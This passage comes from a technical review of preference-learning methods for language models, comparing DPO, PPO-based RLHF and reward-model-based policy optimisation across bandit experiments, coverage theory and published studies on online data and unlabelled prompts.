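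They ran the task twice. In one version the policy uses the same two features as the reward model. In the other it uses two different ones, with sine and cosine swapped. The average optimality gaps were:

| Policy features | DPO | RMB-PO | RMB-PO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reward model | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 |
| Different | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 |

For comparison, a policy that picks actions at random has a gap of 1.20, and one that ignores the prompt and always takes action 0 has a gap of 0.59. So DPO with the wrong features did only a little better than always taking action 0.

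Most of the improvement came from the policy's own responses to the labelled prompts. Moving from DPO to RMB-PO cut the gap by 20% with shared features and by 42% with different ones. Switching to the new prompts cut the remaining gap by about 5% in both versions. With shared features, that 5% is a difference of only 0.0036 between two averages, which could be due to chance.

New prompts could add little here, because twenty random points on a line of length 1 are typically about 0.05 apart and the policy has only two weights.

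### The gain with shared features

Li and colleagues emphasize the version in which the policy has the same good features as the reward model. They conclude that even then, the policy needs to learn the best action on out-of-preference data. The mathematics of the task suggests a different explanation.

Fitting DPO to the labels is the same calculation as fitting the reward model, as in the earlier example where the policy had one parameter shared across all prompts. Here DPO's best weights are the reward model's weights divided by $\beta$. RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ have the same optimum whichever prompts they train on.

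If every optimisation had run to convergence, the three gaps in the first row would therefore be equal. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for reward models and policies drawn from matching classes.

The most likely explanation for the 20% is that training hadn't finished. Li and colleagues fitted the reward model with a convex solver, which finds the exact answer, but trained the policies with AdaGrad, an optimiser whose steps shrink as gradients accumulate. With $\beta = 0.01$ and true reward weights of 1 and 2, the policy's weights should end up near 100 and 200. At their step size of 0.1, AdaGrad moves a weight by about $0.2\sqrt{T}$ in $T$ steps if the gradient stays constant, so getting from 0 to 100 would take about 250,000 steps. In a shorter run, each method stops partway along its own path to the optimum. The result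 may still matter in practice, since nobody trains a language model to the exact optimum either, but it would then reflect how the policies were optimised rather than what the reward model had learned.

### The gain with different features

The larger gain in the second row is partly due to another cause. The following calculation uses Li and colleagues' formulas but does not come from their paper.

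With the swapped features and weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the policy's logit for an action is

$$\theta_1\, k \sin(\pi s) + \theta_2\, \frac{\cos(\pi s)}{k}, \qquad k = a + 1.$$

A good policy has to take action 3 when $s$ is close to 0. The sine is then close to 0 and the logit is about $\theta_2/k$, which is larger for $k=4$ than for $k=1$ only if $\theta_2$ is negative. For $s$ between 0 and 0.5 the cosine is positive, so a negative $\theta_2$ makes the second derivative of the logit in $k$, $2\theta_2\cos(\pi s)/k^3$, negative and the logit concave in $k$.

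The policy can't switch straight from action 3 to action 0 at $s = 0.352$. The two logits would have to be equal at that point, and the middle of a concave curve lies above the straight line between its ends, so actions 1 and 2 would both be more likely than actions 0 and 3. The policy must either pass through actions 2 and 1, the two worst actions on that part of the line, or switch directly only at $s = 0.5$ or later. In learning theory terms, the policy is misspecified because it can't represent the best policy.

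The best deterministic policy with these features, found by numerical search, switches away from action 3 at about $s = 0.37$, action 2 at 0.43 and action 1 at 0.48. Its optimality gap is about 0.08, and no amount of labelled or unlabelled data would reduce it.

DPO would not find this policy even with unlimited labels. Minimising its loss over all prompts and all pairs of actions gives a policy that stops choosing action 3 as early as $s \approx 0.18$ and has a gap of about 0.15. The loss counts every comparison, so the two weights have to approximate the reward differences among all four actions, including ones that a good policy never takes. Training against an accurate reward model sets the weights according to the reward of the actions the policy takes, which gives a gap of about 0.08.

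So RMB-PO would keep an advantage of about 0.07 with unlimited labels, when there is nothing left to generalise. Its measured advantage with 20 labels was 0.20. The two effects interact, so one can't simply subtract 0.07 from 0.20, but a substantial part of the 42% probably arises because the policy could not represent the answer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* contains a general proof that, with exact optimisation, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward is realisable and the policy is misspecified.

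Unfinished training may also have contributed here, since even RMB-PO+ had a gap of 0.27, far above 0.08. In the best policy, $\theta_2$ is about 27 times $\theta_1$, but AdaGrad rescales the steps for each weight separately, so the two weights move at similar speeds early in training. With shared features the target ratio is only 2, which is much easier to reach.

### The neural task

In the neural task, a prompt is a list of 50 numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the policy chooses among ten actions. The true reward is a fixed neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The reward model and the policy are separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and each learns its own features. Li and colleagues used 50 labelled pairs and varied the number of new prompts.

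| Method | Prompts used to train the policy | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50 labelled | 0.4353 |
| RMB-PO | 50 labelled | 0.3230 |
| RMB-PO+ | 100 new | 0.1967 |
| RMB-PO+ | 250 new | 0.1923 |
| RMB-PO+ | 500 new | 0.1855 |

Training on the policy's own responses cut DPO's gap by 26%, about as much as in the linear task with shared features. The new prompts helped far more than before, cutting the remaining gap by 39% with 100 prompts, 40% with 250 and 43% with 500. The first 100 therefore gave 92% of the benefit of all 500.

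The difference between the tasks makes sense given the size of the policy. A network of this shape has about 8,000 weights, enough to store a good action for each of 50 prompts without learning a rule that applies to others. In the linear task, the policy had only two weights for all the prompts, so it could not memorise a separate action for each.

The extra prompts can help by making memorising less useful, so that the policy has to learn whatever regularities the reward model has found. Better coverage of the prompt space can't explain the gain, because a cube in 50 dimensions has $2^{50}$ corners, about $10^{15}$, and 100 prompts cover it hardly better than 50 do. The reward model's regularities come from only 50 noisy labels, which is probably why the gap nearly stops falling. Between 100 and 500 new prompts, the $1/\sqrt{m}$ factor in the prompt error drops by 55%, while the measured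 gap drops by 6%.

The comparison between RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ also changes both which prompts are used and how many. RMB-PO+ trains only on new prompts, and its smallest set in this task is twice the size of the labelled set. The improvement could come from having more prompts or different ones. A run with exactly 50 new prompts, to match the labelled set, would separate the two explanations.

The existing results allow a rough guess at what such a run might show. The three RMB-PO+ gaps fit a curve of the form $A + B/\sqrt{m}$ reasonably well, and extending it back to $m = 50$ gives a gap of about 0.21, compared with the 0.32 measured with the 50 labelled prompts. An extrapolation from three averages is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, most of the gain comes from the prompts being new rather than from their number.

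Memorisation is a plausible explanation, though Li and colleagues didn't test it. A reward model with thousands of weights can memorise 50 labels, and may then score the winning action too highly on a labelled prompt. That action is only the better of two chosen at random from ten (or the worse, if the label was wrong), and the pair included the best action only 20% of the time. A policy trained on those same prompts would learn to repeat these winners. On a new prompt the reward model has no memorised winner, so its scores reflect only the general pattern it has learned.

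### Differences from language-model training

Policy training is easier in the bandits than with text because the average over actions can be computed exactly. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that calculating the optimal policy precisely requires knowing all the available actions. In the bandits, every action contributes to every update, even those the policy would almost never take, whereas a language model learns only from the responses it samples. If the best response to a prompt has a probability of 0.001, eight samples will miss it more than 99% of the time, and the policy then can't learn from the reward model's high score for it.

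*REBEL* (2024), which treats a whole response as one bandit action, points out that the number of possible responses also grows exponentially with their length. Zeng and colleagues give the language model Llama 3 a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows more than $10^{510}$ sequences of 100 tokens. The bandits are also simpler because action 7 is the same action on every prompt, so a network can learn that it tends to be good. A written answer to one question is rarely an answer to another, so a policy has to carry over something more abstract, such as a style or a way of reasoning.

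The bandit experiments probably overstate the benefit of extra data for pretrained models. The small networks have to learn everything about the task from 50 labels, whereas a pretrained policy may already apply a preference learned on one prompt to many others. Li and colleagues give this as the reason it is unclear whether the extra training is needed. Swamy and colleagues note that developers usually give the reward model and the policy the same architecture, and often the same starting checkpoint. This is closer to the linear task with shared features than to the one with different features.

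The reward models in these experiments also make errors only because they have few labels. They can represent the true reward, and the labels come from the true reward plus random noise, so the errors shrink as labels accumulate. Human labellers, by contrast, can be wrong in the same direction on every prompt, as they may have been when they favoured summaries that copied the article.

Suppose a reward model for the linear task made such an error, overrating each step up in action number by 0.5, but was otherwise perfect. It would put the switch from action 3 to action 0 at $s = 0.5$ instead of 0.352, and a policy that followed it exactly would have an optimality gap of 0.11. This gap is larger than any measured with shared features, and adding more prompts would not reduce it.

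## 2024: language-model tests of training on the policy's own responses

In the bandit experiments, policies beat DPO by training on their own responses to the labelled prompts, without any new prompts. In 2024, several groups tested whether language models gain in the same way. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) began by noting that PPO had produced the most successful chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, but DPO often led on academic benchmarks.

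In these studies, training is *offline* when the policy learns from a fixed set of responses. It is *online*, or *on-policy*, when the policy keeps generating new responses and a reward model or another judge scores them. For example, online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy has just generated and a reward model has ranked.

### Responses that nobody compared

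In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, DPO hardly affected the unlabelled response C because each response had its own logit. Xu and colleagues proved that the DPO loss doesn't require C to stay nearly unchanged. Their theorem compares two sets of policies for the same preference data. The first contains every policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward under a reward model with the lowest possible loss. They call these the PPO solutions, assuming that PPO optimises perfectly. The second contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss. It includes all the PPO solutions, along with policies that PPO can't produce.

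The first half of the proof starts with a PPO solution for the reward model $\hat r$. This solution's implicit reward is $\hat r$, up to a constant for each prompt, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already the minimum.

The second half is a counterexample with one prompt and three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The preference data contain a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, its DPO loss is

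$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. A policy with $a = 1$ minimises it, and so does a policy with $a = 0.1$ that puts the remaining 0.9 of the probability on the third response, which appears in no comparison. PPO can't reach the second policy, because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of a reward, and the third response's reference probability is zero. PPO therefore puts all the probability on the first response.

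The same problem arises with noisy labels, not only in the extreme case of a single comparison with no label noise. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer the first response and $\beta = 1$. The loss then fixes the ratio $a/b$ at about 2.7 but does not constrain the sum $a + b$. Probabilities of 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9 minimise the loss as well as any others with the same ratio.

The third response's zero probability matters much more, because a language model gives every text some probability. Rafailov and colleagues had shown that every policy is then the optimum for some reward function. Suppose the reference policy writes the third response once in a million times, and $\beta = 0.1$. If a reward model scored this response 1.53 higher than the first, the exact optimum would favour it by nine to one. In practice, PPO is protected partly because it has to sample a response before it can learn to write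 it. It would need about a million samples to encounter this one, and InstructGPT's entire PPO run had 256,000 episodes.

The theorem also does not determine which of the many minimisers DPO training finds. Xu and colleagues studied this in a small task with eight prompts and eight responses, with one best response for each prompt. The policy and reward model were small neural networks, and the labelled pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best response for each prompt. The researchers credit the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the policy's own responses.

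### Coverage of the preference data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a condition on the preference data. They assume that the reference policy wrote the labelled responses, and ask how much more often some other policy might write a given response. The data have *global coverage* if a single constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

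for every policy, prompt and response. Some policy always writes any response you care to name, so the reference policy has to give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. *Local coverage* asks for the same inequality only for policies within some KL divergence $\kappa$ of the reference policy, with a constant $C_\kappa$ that can be much smaller.

Song and colleagues prove that if the learned reward has a mean squared error of $e$ on responses from the reference policy, the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{e}$ for DPO and $C_\kappa\sqrt{e}$ for RLHF. They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

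Their counterexample again has three responses, and the reference policy never generates the third. This time the rewards are bounded and DPO's implicit reward is nearly right, which answers two objections to the earlier construction. If the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on each of the first two responses and $\beta = 0.1$, both probabilities are $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ times their correct values. Probabilities sum to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. The shortfall is infinite because the KL penalty is infinite for generating a response that the reference policy never generates.

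That infinity comes entirely from the KL penalty. In the same example, the expected true reward falls by at most 9.5% of the difference between the best and worst possible rewards. The result therefore shows that DPO can fail to keep the KL divergence bounded, which is a weaker claim than saying that its responses become arbitrarily bad.

RLHF keeps the divergence finite as long as the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy pays no penalty, so a policy that maximises the objective has to gain at least as much in score as it pays in penalty. The largest possible gain in score is $2R$, which gives

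$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

This limit is the $\kappa$ in the bound for RLHF. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, because a log ratio can be arbitrarily large.

Applying the KL penalty requires samples from the policy, because the KL divergence is an average over the responses the policy writes. If an online policy starts to write strange responses, they appear among its samples and the penalty lowers their probability. DPO computes its log ratios only on the labelled responses, so an unlabelled strange response can gain probability without being included in the calculation.

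Song and colleagues tested this mechanism by itself. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's fresh responses, without scoring those responses for quality. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% and cut the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0.

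So some of the benefit of policy-generated data does not come from a reward model generalising to new text. HyPO still did worse than online RLHF, and Song and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because the learned reward function generalises better.

The coverage constants are no use for predicting how well a real model will perform. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit on the KL divergence is 40. A policy can stay within this limit while always writing one response that the reference policy writes with probability $e^{-40}$, so $C_\kappa$ can be at least $e^{40}$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{17}$.

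Global coverage would require $C_{\text{glo}}$ to exceed $10^{510}$ for 100-token responses in Llama 3's vocabulary. The theorems establish which condition is weaker, but little else about an actual language model.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that coverage also changes during training. They analyse a form of online DPO in which the policy generates a batch of pairs, an oracle labels them, and the policy is trained on the labels before generating the next batch. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the responses the target is likely to give. Let $C$ be the coverage constant at the start, $\varepsilon$ the error allowed in the policy's weights, and $R$ now a limit on the size of those weights. Offline training needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$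 labels, and online training needs on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, offline training needs 100,000 labels and online training needs about 3,900.

The oracle in this analysis labels every batch according to people's true preferences, so the online learner receives new preference information in every round. If a fixed reward model replaced the oracle, the policy would converge to that model's preferences, including its errors. The result therefore supports collecting new human labels more strongly than it supports getting more out of existing ones.

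### PPO against DPO on language models

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on full-size models. In one test, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to put safety first, using SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Models not used in training then graded the results, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, a published model.

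| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO on the labelled pairs | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after first imitating safe responses from the dataset | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO on the policy's own responses, one round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| DPO on the policy's own responses, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |

In the rows with the policy's own responses, a learned reward model chose the preferred responses, and training started from the model that had imitated safe responses. Switching to the policy's own responses made DPO as safe as PPO but did not make it more helpful, and PPO remained far ahead on helpfulness. Cleaning the labelled data also made DPO much safer. Once the researchers had removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe, 95.8% of DPO's responses were safe, though its helpfulness was −2.86.

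On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO scored 0.611 under an outside reward model, DPO trained on the policy's own responses scored 0.678, and PPO scored 0.718. Changing the training responses while keeping the DPO loss therefore closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's responses beat ordinary DPO's 42% of the time, lost 30% of the time, and tied in the rest.

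The programming results look more dramatic but are less relevant here, because test cases supplied the rewards and no reward model had to generalise. On competition problems from CodeContests, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised training and 22.4% after PPO. With DPO, it solved 0% when trained on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs and 3.2% when trained on the policy's own programs. Training on the policy's own responses was therefore clearly not enough for good results.

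These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, because PPO also differs from DPO in having a different loss, a separate reward model and many settings of its own. On APPS, another programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues found that a basic version of PPO lowered the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other refinements raised it to 44.4%. Tuning PPO made a bigger difference than replacing DPO with it. When Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods later that year, PPO's average advantage was only 0.7 points. Swamy and colleagues later removed some of these differences between the methods by using one optimiser for both.

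### The same loss on different responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss fixed and changed where the responses came from. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons, used it to relabel the training pairs in four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and treated its labels as the truth. They trained the offline policy directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to rank pairs of the policy's own responses.

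Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the same training prompts, so the comparison did not involve preference-free prompts. Both minimised the IPO loss, which is related to the DPO loss and pushes the difference between two log ratios towards a fixed target.

On all four datasets, the online policy had a higher win rate than the offline policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its win rate peaked higher. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. The researchers had tried many settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy, so tuning can't easily explain the result. Both policies eventually over-optimised, and their win rates rose and then fell.

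Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations, including that the online policy wins because it learns from a wider range of responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm. On every dataset except general chat, however, training on the fully shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training. The prompts, responses and labels were identical, so neither the range of responses nor the quality of the smaller preference model can explain the difference between the original and shuffled orders.

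A likely reason is that a policy's behaviour changes most when it learns about responses it currently writes. If two responses each have a probability of 0.3, and a training step raises the better one's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, the better response becomes 16 percentage points more likely. If both start at one in a million, the same step makes almost no difference that a user would see. Shuffling means that the policy trains early on many pairs of responses it does not yet write, and late on many it no longer writes.

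Tang and colleagues also trained the offline policy on better responses, using pairs written by the final online policy, but it improved only slightly on the starting model. Scaling the policy up to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap with online training slowly. A simpler loss, in which the policy imitates the winner of each pair, left a gap on two of the three datasets tested. However, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training with this loss, so the range of responses does seem to be what matters in that case.

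A policy's accuracy at ranking the labelled pairs did not predict how well it wrote. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly and online policies slightly under half, but the online policies wrote better responses.

Data close to the starting model did help offline training. Pairs with one response from that model and one from a partly trained online policy worked better than pairs from two trained policies. The better pairs are roughly the data that an online method trains on in its first steps.

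### Replications with newer models

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with the instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The experiments used the same DPO loss in every run and varied only how often the copy of the policy that generated the responses was updated. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses.

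The experiments on general instructions used 1,000 prompts from real users and a published reward model. They measured the result with AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, and corrected for length. For mathematics, a program checked the answers.

| Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval win rate | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
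| Starting model, no training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| 100 | – | 58.9% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| 5 | 78.7% | – |
| 1 (fully online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Refreshing the responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 30 points, with the same prompts, reward model and loss. With GPT-4o as the judge, win rates were lower, but refreshing still raised them from 38.3% to 60.1%. The responses didn't have to be perfectly fresh, which fits the earlier study's finding that light shuffling did no harm. The external reward model was trained on other people's labels, so the absolute gains are larger than a fixed set of labels could explain. This doesn't affect the comparison between refresh rates.

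Li and Khashabi (2025) object in *SIMPLEMIX* that earlier comparisons often changed the algorithm along with the data. This objection applies to comparisons of PPO with DPO, but much less to the IPO experiments. Li and Khashabi ran DPO on response pairs from a pool of other models and on pairs from the model being trained, and found little difference on average. Llama 3.1's AlpacaEval win rate was 27.9% with other models' responses and 27.3% with its own. Tülu 3's win rates were 14.2% and 15.2%, respectively.

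The two studies appear to conflict because they use "on-policy" differently. Li and Khashabi sampled the model's responses once, before training, which Lanchantin and colleagues call offline. Together, the results suggest that the source of the first batch of responses matters less than whether the policy generates new responses during training.

Sampling more responses per prompt does not reliably improve results. In Li, Xu and Yu's error analysis, more samples could only reduce the response error. But when Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, raised the number from 5 to 200 and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt, results fluctuated or got worse. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, they recovered about three points by choosing a winner and a loser each about two standard deviations from the mean score. The error analysis doesn't cover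 this case, because what DPO learns depends on which two responses it compares. The most extreme pairs also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

### When the policy's own responses help

The size of the benefit depends on where the best responses lie. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) showed this with tasks whose true reward was a simple function of response length. They fitted a reward model to labelled pairs, trained a policy against it with PPO, and varied how stale the policy's responses were at each update.

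When the shortest response was best, the starting policy rarely wrote anything close to the optimum, and training on fresher responses led to shorter text and a higher true reward. The advantage grew when the researchers also truncated 95% of the labelled responses, which made the preference data unlike the policy's own writing. When the best length was the average length in the data, freshness made almost no difference. Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO on the two tasks where the optimum was far from the starting policy's responses, and tied with it on the third.

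A policy can reach a distant optimum in stages. Suppose the best responses have fewer than 50 words, and the policy's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Only about 0.1% of responses are that short, so the first batch has very few to learn from. Once training has lowered the mean to 150, the share rises to about 2.3%, and the next batch is much more informative. If the best responses are already common at the start, the first batch contains plenty of them and later batches add little.

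Tajwar and colleagues argue that real preferences usually resemble the distant case, because labellers tend to favour responses much longer than those the starting policy writes. In a test on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a large reward model replaced the human labeller, and training on fresher responses again gave higher true reward.

Moving in stages requires the policy to write something worth preferring in the first place, and weaker models often don't. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on the same prompts, with the same automatic judge labelling every pair. The figures are AlpacaEval win rates after one round:

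| Model | Before training | Pairs from other models | Pairs from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B (before preference training) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The changes for Phi-2 were small, but Zephyr clearly did better with the other models' responses. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also reports that a Mistral model with only supervised training gained more from pairs written by a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, than from its own. Two models that had already been instruction-tuned gained more from their own pairs.

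Which responses are better to train on also depends on the task. In Li and Khashabi's experiments with Llama 3.1, training on the model's own responses gave win rates 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding than training on other models' responses. Other models' responses did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations, where a wider range of answers can be good. An equal mixture had an overall win rate of 29.4%, higher than either source alone.

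After training on other models' responses, a model can also gain more from its own. Sun and colleagues gave Zephyr a second round of training, starting from the version that had reached 20.8% after training on other models' responses. More of the same data raised this to 23.8%, while Zephyr's own responses raised it to 33.3%.

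## 2024 to 2026: language-model tests of adding new prompts

Most comparisons of online and offline training gave both policies the same prompts, so they could measure the value of fresh responses but not of new prompts. Measuring the value of new prompts requires comparing RMB-PO (labelled prompts) with RMB-PO+ (preference-free prompts), using equal numbers of prompts and the same reward model. Researchers then have to evaluate the results with something other than that reward model. In Li and colleagues' neural bandit task, new prompts cut the optimality gap by about 40%. Language models have usually gained much less, and some have got worse.

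### DPO and PPO with the same labels

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to this design in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts one at a time. Their policy was Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model built on Llama 2, and they tested each version on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before preference training, Tülu 2 averaged 56.8 across these benchmarks.

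They first trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO on each of five preference datasets, without adding any new prompts. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. PPO scored higher overall on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. On average, it did better in coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse in truthfulness (by 2.5).

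The best results came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 response pairs with ratings from GPT-4. With this data, DPO averaged 61.0 and PPO 62.2. PPO generated one response per prompt, half as many as the labelled pairs contained, so its advantage did not require a large amount of unlabelled text. PPO did use more computation, taking about three days compared with nine hours for DPO.

### Prompts aimed at one benchmark

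Ivison and colleagues then studied the prompts. They used four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, each fitted to either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. To compare the reward models directly, they had each one pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model. This raised the average score on the long-answer benchmarks by 5.8 points for the 13B UltraFeedback model and 7.3 for the 13B mixture model. The 70B models gained more, at 10.3 and 9.5 points.

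The target was GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Ivison and colleagues trained policies on three sets of prompts:

- problems from GSM8K's own training set;
- maths questions from a variety of other datasets;
- 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts, as a control.

The reward model alone scored the policy's answers, without checking them against the correct solutions.

Both 70B reward models produced large improvements with the GSM8K training problems. The best policy solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% before preference training. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with either set of maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B mixture model and the 70B UltraFeedback model also gave poor results with the general maths questions, which were similar to the test problems but unlike most of the reward models' training data.

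New prompts account for only part of the 16-point gain, because PPO had already reached 58% with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model and the full set of UltraFeedback prompts. The remaining four points may be noise. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions, and the standard error of the difference between two scores on a test that size is about five points. However, the targeted set was only about a third as large as the full set, so targeting may at least reach a similar score with fewer prompts.

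### A broader mix of prompts

Because developers usually want a model that is good at many things, Ivison and colleagues looked for 20,000 maths and 20,000 coding prompts in UltraFeedback and two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They discarded the responses, added the prompts to UltraFeedback's own, and sampled the pool down to UltraFeedback's original size. Up to about 40% of the prompts in the final mix were therefore not in the training data of the UltraFeedback reward models.

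| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, broader mix | Overall average, UltraFeedback prompts | Overall average, broader mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The broader mix lowered the overall average with all four reward models and didn't consistently improve maths or coding. The losses are small enough to be noise. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for PPO with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model in their main comparison but 61.7 for the same setup in an appendix, a gap about as large as the one between the two sets of prompts. It is therefore safer to conclude that the new prompts didn't help than that they did harm. Training on the whole pool, without downsampling, didn't help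 either.

Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already diverse enough to cover maths and coding. If so, the new prompts added little new information, as in the linear bandit task.

A policy built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did far worse. With the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, its average score fell from 65.8 on UltraFeedback prompts to 58.9 on the broader mix, below the 61.3 it had before preference training. Its reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6, although the mix contained extra maths. This is a single result, and so large a loss may be due to an unstable training run as much as to the prompts. Ivison and colleagues had seen PPO collapse in some longer runs.

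### Hundreds of thousands of prompts

These experiments used at most about 100,000 prompts, which may have been too few. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200,000 prompts for policy training and tracked a 9-billion-parameter model, GLM4-9B, as it trained on them. Its reward model had learned from preferences and, for maths and code, from labels marking answers right or wrong.

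Scores on maths and programming benchmarks rose quickly at first and then barely rose, while the training reward kept climbing. This looks like the start of over-optimisation, and Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are the cause.

The curve doesn't isolate the effect of new prompts, because each later batch also added more optimisation against the same reward model. A second run that repeated the early prompts for the same number of steps would separate the two effects. If that run levelled off at a lower score, the later prompts were helping even though the main curve looked flat, whereas the same score would mean they added nothing.

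Hou and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 16, keeping the number of training steps about the same. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number from one to four. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 before reinforcement learning to 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 53.5 with four and 53.6 with sixteen. On AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, using sixteen responses made the policy clearly worse.

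Neither adding prompts nor adding responses kept improving results. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter policy.

New prompts helped more when they came with labels. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions, each marked right or wrong, to up to 11,000 maths questions. For a fixed number of labelled solutions, spreading them over more questions worked better. They advise collecting as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of high-quality ones for the policy.

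*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a later model in the Tülu series, describes a similar result for DPO. Adding preference pairs for new prompts improved the policy, while adding pairs with different responses to the same prompts did little. Each new prompt came with a preference label, so it also added information about preferences. The result supports labelling a wide range of prompts, but it is not evidence about the effect of unlabelled prompts.

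### Five million prompts, and the tenth worth keeping

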